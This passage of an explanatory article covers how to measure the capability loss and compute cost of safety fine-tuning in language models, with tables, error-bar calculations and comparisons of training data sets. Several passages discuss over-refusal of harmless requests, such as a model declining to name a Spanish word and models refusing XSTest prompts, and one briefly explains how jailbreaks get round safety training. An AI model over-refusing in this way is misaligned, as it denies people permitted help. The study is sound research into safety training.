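# Reporting the capability cost and compute of safety fine-tuning

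## Safety fine-tuning and the three kinds of cost

Safety fine-tuning is training that a developer gives a language model, after the model has learned to predict text, so that it will refuse harmful requests or otherwise follow the developer's safety rules. It can lower the model's scores on harmless tasks such as mathematics or programming, a loss called its capability cost. It also uses chips, staff, money and time. Developers occasionally publish figures for both costs, and readers often confuse them with each other and with a third, what a company spends on filters and monitors around the finished model.

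### From pretraining to safety fine-tuning

A developer trains a language model in stages, each of which adjusts the same set of numbers, called the model's weights. Most companies describe these stages only in outline. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, has published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so they are a convenient example.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the compute. The model reads text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger of its models, with 32 billion weights, trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens this way, then went through two much shorter stages on selected mathematics, code and long documents. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but it may well continue a user's question with more questions. All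 later training is called post-training.

In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce good answers to sample requests. Preference tuning then trains it to favour answers that people, or other models, rate higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for both with InstructGPT, OpenAI's reworking of its GPT-3 model. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt in a set of 33,000, and the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to shift the language model's weights towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The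 Olmo 3 team used a newer method, direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers and needs no reward model.

Many developers have added reasoning training since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024. In this training, a model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, a program checks the answer, and reinforcement learning makes reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

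Where safety fine-tuning fits into this sequence varies. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts it last, after reasoning training, a simplification taken from DeepSeek's account of its R1 model. Olmo 3 has no separate safety stage. The supervised mix for its 32-billion-weight reasoning model includes safety prompts alongside mathematics, code and ordinary chat. The safety prompts make up 86,224 of the 2,253,916 prompts, a little under 4 per cent. The model's safety score kept rising in later stages, from 64.8 after supervised training to 83.6 after a long extra run of reinforcement learning advertised for its gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

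Safety fine-tuning is defined by its purpose and is only sometimes a separate training stage, which makes its compute harder to account for. A developer can time a separate stage, but has to estimate the compute used by safety prompts that are mixed with other training data. If those prompts make up 4 per cent of the mixture, they may use more or less than 4 per cent of the compute, because some answers are much longer than others.

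### What a training example changes

Huang and colleagues print two training examples. In the first, the request is "Say something bad", and the target answer contains a fixed thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a polite refusal and an offer of other help. In the second, the request is for classified details of FBI investigations, and the target answer contains several paragraphs of reasoning about why a person might ask, what the law says and who could get hurt, followed by a refusal. The researchers trained on 1,000 examples of one kind or the other, making five passes through them.

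Safety fine-tuning works like any other supervised training. The model assigns a probability to each token of the target answer, and training adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely after the request. With enough examples, the effect spreads to similar requests. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a way to see this change. A safety-trained model answers harmful questions, and the researchers compare each token's probability under that model and under its base model. They keep the 50 tokens with the widest gaps as the ones the trained model mainly relies on for safe answers.

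Safety fine-tuning seems to change little inside the network. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied three training methods on artificial data and found that all of them changed the weights only slightly, in a way that sorts inputs into a safe cluster and an unsafe one. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the training, lands nearer the safe cluster, and the model processes it as an ordinary request.

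Huang and colleagues asked a reasoning model called s1.1-32B for "the f word" in Spanish. Before safety training, it reasoned for more than 700 words and found the correct verb. After training on the short refusals, it declined at once. After training on the long, reasoned refusals, it tried to answer but wrongly said that Spanish has no direct equivalent beginning with f. The researchers tentatively suspect that the training had weakened its reasoning, though a single conversation can't establish that. The question may not have been harmful, since a student of Spanish could ask it. In that case, the immediate refusal was also a fault, which researchers call over-refusal.

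Not all safety fine-tuning teaches refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. The reward falls with the severity of any unsafe content and rises with helpfulness, including indirect help such as suggesting a safer alternative. A model can therefore earn reward for partially answering a request that older training would have taught it to refuse.

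### Leike's three costs

Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, divides the costs into three kinds in a 2022 post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He uses "alignment tax" to mean any additional cost of aligning an AI system, which means getting it to do what people intend. The three kinds are performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes.

There is a performance tax on a capability X if the more aligned model's performance on X, Z′, is lower than the unaligned pretrained model's performance, Z. The tax is defined separately for each capability, so a model can get worse at translation and better at something else. Leike notes that alignment training does sometimes raise benchmark scores.

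Leike also proposes measuring the drop in extra compute. If the aligned model needs T per cent more compute when answering to get from Z′ back to Z, the tax is T per cent. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 per cent. Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. He gives its tax as 40 per cent, but counting only the extra answers, as the first example does, it should be 30. An advantage of this measure is that compute can be converted into money. However, it works only where more attempts help, and they may not help much with a task that the model has learned to refuse.

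The development tax covers researcher time, compute and payment for human feedback. Leike guessed, roughly by his own account, that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3. The compute alone was less than 2 per cent of GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues give 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit explained below) for the supervised training of the largest model and 60 for the reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for GPT-3. Leike's estimate is higher because it also counts people and software, so quoting either figure without saying what it covers can mislead by a factor of ten.

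Neither figure is a cost of safety fine-tuning in the narrow sense, because InstructGPT mainly learned to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it usually follows them even when doing so could cause harm.

The time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time it takes to get from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one. Leike writes that for GPT-3, collecting prompts, demonstrations and comparisons, then training and testing, took about nine months. By the time of his post, his team could reuse data and software to get a pretty good model in three months. Such delays don't necessarily use much compute. The Olmo 3 team spent about 9 of its 56 days on post-training the 32-billion-weight model, and lost at least one of those days to unstable machines.

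Reducing one of the three costs can increase another. OpenAI recovered most of InstructGPT's benchmark losses by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which took more computation. Huang and colleagues trained a model on short refusals in ten minutes on eight chips, but its average score on three reasoning tests fell by roughly half.

### Where "alignment tax" comes from

Researchers usually trace the phrase to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits them with the first study of the tax. They probably did not coin the phrase, because the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *alignment tax* cites an earlier talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, published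 in April 2020.

Askell and colleagues put a long prompt, made of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, in front of each model's input, and in some tests trained the prompt's effect into the weights. This was also not safety fine-tuning. With the prompt, small models got worse at writing code, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion weights, got somewhat better. Models of every size did slightly worse on a word-prediction test called Lambada. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might well reduce capability more.

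The meaning of the phrase has since changed with the training methods. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to benchmark losses from preference tuning. Huang and colleagues introduced "safety tax" for the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training, and *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) defines this tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score from just before safety training to after it. The comparison point has changed. Leike compares with the pretrained model, so the measured gap includes the effects of instruction tuning and everything else in post-training. To measure the effect of safety fine-tuning alone, the right comparison is with a version that lacks only the safety training, called the reference model. The *SAVeR$^2$* formula attributes the whole drop to safety training, which is correct only if nothing else differed between the two versions.

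Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, defines the tax geometrically, objecting that a difference in benchmark scores is not yet a theory. If safety and a given skill each correspond to a direction in the model's internal representation, the tax rate on that skill is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. The rate is 0 when the directions are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. In principle, one could then estimate the loss of skill before training. The definition assumes that such single directions exist, and in practice people still measure the tax by subtracting benchmark scores.

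### Units of compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The petaflop/s-day that OpenAI used is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU) running for one hour. FLOP measure the amount of calculation, while GPU-hours measure how long somebody had to own or rent the hardware.

Converting between GPU-hours and FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and the fraction of it that training uses. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes an Nvidia A100 with a peak of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 40 per cent utilisation and a rent of $1.50 an hour. On those assumptions, one GPU-hour provides about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and pretraining a model with 4 billion weights on 320 billion tokens costs about $26,000.

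A reinforcement learning run can look large in GPU-hours but modest in FLOP, because idle chips add GPU-hours without adding FLOP. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that the chips updating Olmo 3's weights were idle about three quarters of the time while they waited for other chips to finish generating answers.

The runs included in a total matter just as much. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning behind its released model and states that its table omits tests, retries and discarded runs. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues attribute 82.2 per cent of all GPU-hours, excluding the generation of training data, to experiments and failed runs. Both tables break compute down by training stage, but neither has a row for safety.

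### Who wants the numbers

For a commercial model, the natural place to look for figures like these is the system card, which the developer publishes with the model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

Buyers care about performance. Leike argues that where several companies sell similar models, customers who need a capability will move to whichever model has kept all of it, and that even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive because switching suppliers is easy. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he grants that the products differed in other ways. A much larger tax can be tolerable when a company uses a model for its own safety research. If that work would cost 1 per cent of the next model's budget, a tax of 1,000 per cent raises it only to 11 per cent.

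Researchers want the numbers to choose between methods. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers may not adopt a technique that causes a large capability loss, however well it works, and they presented InstructGPT's small losses as good news for that reason. A regulator considering a safety requirement needs to know how much it would reduce the product's capability and raise the developer's costs. And when a company has promised to devote a share of its compute to safety, outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise unless they know what it counted.

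Developers benefit from reporting a small capability cost, which reassures customers, and a large safety budget, which earns credit with governments, staff and the public. They can shade either figure without writing anything false, by picking benchmarks on which the safety-trained model happens to do well or by counting as safety spending work that would have made the model more useful anyway. This incentive is not evidence that any developer has done so, and a report of a small cost and a large budget may be accurate. Others have reason to make costs look high. A company that opposes a new rule would like compliance to look expensive, and a researcher with a remedy for the safety tax has a better paper if the tax was large to begin with.

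## Measuring capability loss by comparing two versions of a model

To measure a capability cost, a researcher gives the same harmless tasks to the safety-trained version of a model and to a reference version, then compares their scores. Let J be a version's expected score, averaged over tasks of some kind and over the answers the model might give to each. The change is J(safety-trained) − J(reference), and when it is negative, its size is the capability cost. Choosing the reference and telling a real drop from chance are harder than calculating the difference.

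### The "Safety Tax" results

The main model in Huang and colleagues' experiment was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built on Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary chat model. Huang and colleagues trained one version of it on the short refusals, a set they call DirectRefusal, and another on the long, reasoned ones from a set called SafeChain.

They tested reasoning with 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition; GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions; and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. To test safety, they asked 1,000 harmful questions. The harmful score is the percentage of replies that a moderation model judged harmful.

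| | Qwen-32B-instruct | s1.1-32B | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.67 | 40.00 | 13.33 | 30.00 |
| GPQA | 40.40 | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 |
| MATH500 | 65.20 | 91.60 | 48.80 | 87.40 |
| Average | 40.76 | 63.40 | 32.49 | 56.31 |
| Harmful score | 16.70 | 60.40 | 0.80 | 30.80 |

They repeated the GPQA and safety tests on two more reasoning models built on the same Qwen model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek32B for short) and LIMO32B.

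| | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek32B, GPQA | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 |
| DeepSeek32B, harmful score | 50.70 | 6.30 | 42.10 |
| LIMO32B, GPQA | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 |
| LIMO32B, harmful score | 29.50 | 1.20 | 30.50 |

Training on the short refusals made all three models much safer but much worse at GPQA. SafeChain's results are less consistent across the models. After training on it, LIMO32B lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer.

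### Choosing the reference

Huang and colleagues measure capability loss against s1.1-32B just before safety training. On that basis, training on short refusals (DirectRefusal) lowered average reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, and training on long ones (SafeChain) lowered it by 7.1. Measured against the Qwen chat model in the same table, the SafeChain version gained 15.6 points and the DirectRefusal version lost 8.3. The reference model also affects the safety results, since SafeChain roughly halves the harmful score of s1.1-32B but leaves it nearly twice as high as Qwen's.

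Both subtractions are correct. The one from Qwen measures the combined effect of reasoning training and safety training. Leike's comparison with the pretrained model is broader, and suits a developer who wants to know how post-training as a whole changed a skill. However, pretrained models are awkward to test because they only continue text.

When safety training comes last, the natural reference is the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from just before it. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this checkpoint and counts any capability gain as a tax of zero. The definition is harmless in itself, but averaging the results can overstate the tax. Suppose the safety training has no effect and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points. About half of studies will find a drop by chance, the other half will record a zero, and the average "tax" will be about 2 points.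 Publishing the signed difference avoids this bias.

When a developer mixes safety examples with the other training data, as the Olmo 3 team did, no checkpoint has had all of the training except the safety part. A different baseline, which Sun and colleagues use in their derivation, is more helpful here. At each training step, they compare the model's reasoning performance after an update on both safety and reasoning data with its performance after an update on the reasoning data alone. To a first approximation, the difference is −η⟨g_s, g_r⟩, where η is the step size and g_s and g_r are the gradients, the vectors that set the direction in which each kind of data moves the weights. If the gradients partly oppose each other, the inner product is negative and adding the safety data makes reasoning performance worse than it would be after the reasoning-only update.

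The two baselines can give different results. Suppose a model scores 60 before a training stage that mixes reasoning and safety examples and 63 after it, but would have scored 66 without the safety examples. The model shows no capability loss against the earlier checkpoint but a 3-point loss against the reasoning-only model. The second figure is a better measure of the loss from safety training because it compares two options the developer had. To get this figure for a whole model, the developer has to train a second model on the same data minus the safety examples, which may mean paying for much of post-training twice.

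### Helpful-only models

Some companies already have something close to the second version this comparison needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model that has no safeguards. Anthropic uses it to measure dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses will do badly on a virology test however much it knows, and the low score would be falsely reassuring. For several biology tests, Anthropic took its scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and the experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help generally used one too. For its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version on influence campaigns. That version fell well short of being able to run a campaign by itself, and the fully trained model refused.

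Companies seldom publish ordinary coding or mathematics scores for these versions. Anthropic writes in the introductory section of its card that results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified. Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful change to that section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the November card for the next models. The card doesn't explain the choice, but there are some plausible reasons. Customers can't buy the helpful-only version, and the company's risk rules cover weapons and sabotage, not how much mathematical ability a model lost before release. A published gap might also prompt customers to ask for the unrestricted model.

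Such scores would help, but they would not isolate the effect of safety training. An earlier snapshot has had less training of every kind, so comparing it with the final model would mix the effect of safety training with that of the other training it missed. A helpful-only model may keep some refusals and differ from the final model in other ways. Anthropic observed that its version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. It also suspects that certain faults, such as presenting guessed doses and yields as figures, may be more pronounced in that version. A good reference would be a helpful-only model from the same stage of training, with the same amount of other data. Anthropic lets outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, so an outside comparison is conceivable.

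Comparing Fable with Mythos does not measure the capability lost to safety fine-tuning, even though one is more restricted than the other. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The loss from safety fine-tuning is therefore the same in both, and any gap between their scores comes from the safeguards.

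### Comparing at equal safety

A method that barely changes a model will reduce its capability and its harmfulness only slightly, which makes it hard to rank the two data sets that Huang and colleagues tried. DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's reasoning accuracy by over four times as much as SafeChain did, but left only 8 harmful replies in 1,000, compared with 308 for SafeChain. The model lost 0.52 points of reasoning accuracy per point of reduction in harmful score with DirectRefusal, and 0.24 with SafeChain. Comparing these ratios is fair only if each further reduction in harm lowers accuracy by the same amount, and removing the last few harmful replies could easily lower accuracy the most per reply.

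A better method is to plot capability against harmfulness for several versions of the model, made by training with different amounts of safety data or by saving a checkpoint after each epoch (one pass through the data). The researcher can then compare two training methods at the same harmful score. The "Safety Tax" tables give only the end point for each method, but that is enough for a rough bound. Suppose an operator sent each request at random to either the original s1.1-32B or its DirectRefusal version, in about equal shares. The combined system would have a harmful score of 30.8, the same as SafeChain's, and an average reasoning loss of about 15.4 points. DirectRefusal therefore need not lose more than that at this level of safety, and a shorter training run might lose much less. SafeChain's loss of 7.1 points is still lower, but the gap is far smaller than at the end points, where DirectRefusal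 loses 30.9.

The choice of when to stop training can matter as much as the choice of method. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tracks refusal training epoch by epoch and finds that more training can reduce over-refusal while increasing compliance with harmful requests, though not steadily. It recommends choosing the stopping point from the measured trade-off instead of assuming that the final epoch is best. It also suggests that a comparison has to hold the refusal rate on harmless requests equal. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so two versions with the same score on harmful requests may differ greatly in how many harmless ones they refuse.

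OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. It reports a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one axis without a loss on the other. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations without system-level safeguards, which is right for studying the weights. But the chart compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, not with a version of Astra that lacks safety training, and the helpfulness axis mainly concerns needless refusals and lecturing. The chart is good evidence that OpenAI's trade-off between safety and helpfulness has improved, but it doesn't measure how safety training affected Astra's reasoning.

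### Adding the missing error bars

The "Safety Tax" tables have no error bars, so a reader has to calculate them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two separately reported scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference.

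For GPQA, n has to be inferred from the scores. Every GPQA score in the tables is a whole multiple of 1/198, which identifies the test as GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. s1.1-32B answered 116 correctly before safety training and 102 after SafeChain, a drop of 7.1 points. The standard error is about 3.5 points for each score and 5.0 for the difference, so the drop has a 95% margin of error of 9.8 points and is compatible with no loss. After DirectRefusal, the model answered 70 correctly, a drop of 23.2 points from the original score, which is too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

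The same calculation for every test gives these losses for s1.1-32B, in points, with 95 per cent intervals:

| | Questions | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 26.7 ± 21.3 | 10.0 ± 24.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 23.2 ± 9.6 | 7.1 ± 9.8 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 42.8 ± 5.0 | 4.2 ± 3.8 |
| Average of the three | | 30.9 ± 8.0 | 7.1 ± 8.7 |

The DirectRefusal loss is beyond doubt for this model. The SafeChain loss is less certain, and the average obscures it. AIME has only 30 questions but counts as much as MATH500, which has 500, so it contributes about 84 per cent of the variance in the average. If every question counts equally, the SafeChain version got 548 of 728 right and the original got 586. That is a loss of 5.2 points, with a margin of error of a little under 4, which excludes zero. Choosing the weights after seeing the results can easily mislead, so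 this shouldn't count for too much. Still, SafeChain probably made s1.1-32B somewhat worse at these tests, by anywhere from 1 or 2 points to 9.

AIME is a particularly poor test for this. Each answer is worth 3.3 points, so the 10-point drop after SafeChain is three answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models, including a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Scores moved by 5 to 15 points between runs and varied most on AIME and another short mathematics test. Several published improvements from reinforcement learning were no larger than this variation.

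### Comparing question by question

The intervals above are wider than they need to be because they are calculated as if the two versions had answered different questions, when both answered the same ones. In a paired comparison, the researcher subtracts one version's score from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error from those differences. A question that both versions get right, or both get wrong, adds almost nothing to the standard error.

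On GPQA, the fall from 116 to 102 correct answers could mean that the SafeChain version lost 14 correct answers and gained none. The paired standard error would then be 1.8 points, and the drop would be nearly four standard errors. It could also mean that the model lost 34 and gained 20. The standard error would then be 3.7 points, and the drop would fall just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. The paper reports only the totals, which are the same in both cases.

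Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how to estimate the paired standard error without the individual answers. He compared many pairs of models on many tests and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. On GPQA Diamond that is 3.5 points, so the SafeChain drop is 2.0 standard errors, almost exactly at the threshold. This is about the best estimate a reader can make from the published table alone.

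A researcher who has the models' answers can make a better comparison with almost no extra work. *evalci* (2026) presents software that uses decades-old statistical routines to make paired comparisons directly from the output of LM Evaluation Harness, the test suite that Huang and colleagues used. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to several models tested on the same questions, so it can handle the one reference and two safety-trained versions here at once.

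### Asking each question many times

A reasoning model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Wang calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the prediction noise, so it helps more when prediction noise is larger than data noise.

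For two similar models, prediction noise is usually larger. Wang compares two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, much as a safety-trained model and its reference do, on a test of 500 software repairs. The gap between them was 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison with one answer per task, and 3.5 when he averaged the results over five successive checkpoints. He calculates that on HumanEval, a programming test of 164 problems, the smallest statistically significant gap falls from 11 points with unpaired single answers to between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging.

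Miller gives an example with 198 questions, the same number as GPQA Diamond, and calculates how large a true difference between two models must be for a paired test to detect it 80 per cent of the time. On his assumptions about how difficult the questions are and how far the models agree on them, the difference must be at least 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Extending his formula to an unlimited number of answers lowers the minimum only to about 6.6 points. A test of this size would therefore often miss a capability loss of 5 points, however many times the researcher repeated it, and detecting smaller losses requires more questions. By Miller's formula, detecting a 3-point difference would require about 970 questions even with no prediction noise.

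Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove prediction noise. In one of his examples, a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At zero temperature, the model is certain to get each question either right or wrong, and the variance between questions triples. The total noise is no lower than with a single ordinary answer per question, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

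Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests as short as AIME. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) uses 32 answers per question and reports a standard deviation between seeds of only 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME. Using that many answers makes the score on those 30 problems repeatable, but it doesn't mean that the problems measure mathematical ability to within a point.

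### Training the model more than once

The comparisons so far are between two fixed sets of weights, but safety fine-tuning itself involves randomness, partly because the order of the examples depends on a seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers repeated the same fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed, a check they had at first left out. The benchmark's sampling error was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large, so they had been treating differences as meaningful that were smaller than the variation between runs.

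Safety scores also vary with the random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same harmless data, and its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. In *Safety for Whom?*, over-refusal on one test differed by up to 8 percentage points between two seeds, while the rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points. A curve of capability against harmfulness therefore needs error bars on both axes.

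Researchers disagree about how much weight to give variation between training seeds. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) counts one recipe as better than another only if the gain exceeds that variation. Wang objects that this is not the usual statistical standard, since a few unlucky seeds can ruin their training runs, and rerunning the same questions does not reveal data noise. When he compared pairs of seeds, he found more statistically significant differences than chance would predict on one test and fewer on another.

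Much of this disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. A company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release lost ability needs good measurements of that model and its reference, not runs with other seeds. A claim that SafeChain training damages reasoning needs several training runs because it is about a method. Huang and colleagues report a single run for each combination of model and data set. Each run took ten to fifteen minutes, so repeats would have needed little compute. Their DirectRefusal result is large enough, and consistent enough across three models, that more seeds would be unlikely to overturn it. The SafeChain result could well change with another seed.

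### When no loss appears

Noise can also hide a capability loss. DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point on GPQA after SafeChain training, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a closely related model wrote SafeChain's answers. This explanation is reasonable, but the unpaired interval around the 1-point loss runs from a 9-point gain to an 11-point loss. That range includes the 7-point loss of s1.1-32B, so the two models may have lost the same amount of capability.

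A developer who reports "no significant loss" on a short test is in the same position. To show that the loss is small, the developer has to name the largest acceptable loss before running the test, and then show that the whole interval lies below it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests and also a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference where there is none. These checks are useful because error bars can be wrong. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Solomon Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. On Miller's assumptions, measuring a capability loss to within 2 points either way would take more than a thousand questions, each answered many times by both versions.

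## How large the measured losses are, and what they depend on

Published losses from safety fine-tuning range from zero to almost 40 points of average reasoning accuracy, and a few studies report gains. Much of this variation comes from the training method. The same model can lose most of its mathematics score or very little, depending on the source of its training answers and how much of the network the training can change.

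### Early losses from preference tuning

The first losses to attract attention came from preference tuning, which trains models for much more than safety. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on French-to-English translation, and on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. Mixing pretraining text into the training reversed most of these losses, and the contractors who rated the answers liked them no less.

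Lin and colleagues later made a broader study of the same effect. As Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, summarise it, preference tuning reduced models' abilities in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering, and model merging was the best of the remedies tested. In its simplest form, merging averages each weight's values before and after tuning:

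θ = (1 − w) θ_before + w θ_after

A developer chooses w between 0 and 1 to set how much of the tuning to keep. Merging needs no further training, so trying many values takes little compute. Wang and colleagues note that merging still leaves a slight loss.

Model size seemed to matter too. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 that training for helpfulness and harmlessness made models with fewer than about 10 billion weights less capable but larger ones more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released o1, cites this result as its main evidence. But the gain may have come from the helpfulness training rather than the safety training.

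### Who wrote the answers

Safety data sets usually contain answers written by another model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* proposes that this causes the capability loss, because training a model on text unlike its own also shifts its mathematical reasoning away from what it learned in reasoning training.

The proposed remedy, called DGR, has the model rewrite the data before training on it. The researchers show the model the reasoning from each example and ask it to restate that reasoning in its own words, then do the same with the final answer. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens, or the model comments on the task instead of doing it, they keep the original text. They then fine-tune the model as usual.

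The experiment used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the main model in the "Safety Tax" experiments, and three data sets of about 1,000 examples each: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. The answers in STAR-1 contain reasoning based on written safety policies, and those in R1-ACT follow fixed steps to assess whether a request is harmful. The reasoning score below is the average of scores on GPQA Diamond, MATH500, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects). The safety score is the average percentage of safe replies on three tests.

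| | Reasoning | Loss from original model | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B before safety training | 57.8 | | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, as published | 18.5 | 39.3 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 9.1 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1, as published | 40.7 | 17.1 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 13.7 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT, as published | 21.1 | 36.7 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 15.5 | 98.4 |

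The paper's abstract reports improvements of 30.2% on DirectRefusal and 21.2% on R1-ACT. These are percentage-point gains from training on the rewritten data instead of the published data. Even the models trained on the rewritten data reason worse than the original model, s1.1-7B, did before safety training. The abstract omits STAR-1, where rewriting recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost.

In the first of two further experiments, the researchers increased the number of unrewritten DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, and reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent. In the second, they kept the number of examples at 600 and increased the rewritten share from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent. The 16.4 and 29.0 per cent results both appear to come from runs on 600 unrewritten examples, yet they differ by almost 13 points, so single runs of this kind are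 probably quite noisy.

The researchers also found that as accuracy fell, the trained models' answers to mathematics problems resembled the original model's answers less. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because a model that has become worse at mathematics will write different answers whatever the cause. The rewriting experiments are better evidence because they change the data directly, but they don't isolate the effect of familiar wording, since rewriting also replaces DirectRefusal's single fixed thought with varied text.

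Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, had already made a similar comparison. They trained two DeepSeek reasoning models, R1-7B and R1-8B, separately on two sets of answers to the same 40,000 requests. GPT-3.5, an older chat model, wrote one set. R1-70B, a larger model from the same DeepSeek family, wrote the other, called SafeChain, which includes its chain of thought. R1-8B's score on MATH-500 fell from 86.6 to 70.0 after training on the GPT-3.5 answers, but only to 83.2 after training on SafeChain. The GPT-3.5 answers also made the model much safer, with 98.1 per cent of its replies to a set of harmful requests judged safe, against 62.3 per cent for SafeChain, so part of the difference in capability may come from the difference in safety.

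Very little data may be enough to teach refusal. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the safety score of s1.1-7B from 38.3 to 89.3. If reasoning accuracy falls steadily with the number of examples, as in the dose experiment, going from 10 to 1,000 examples causes much of the accuracy loss but adds only the last ten points of safety. But on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the versions trained on 10 and on 1,000 examples both refused about half, while the original model refused none.

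### Changing fewer directions in the network

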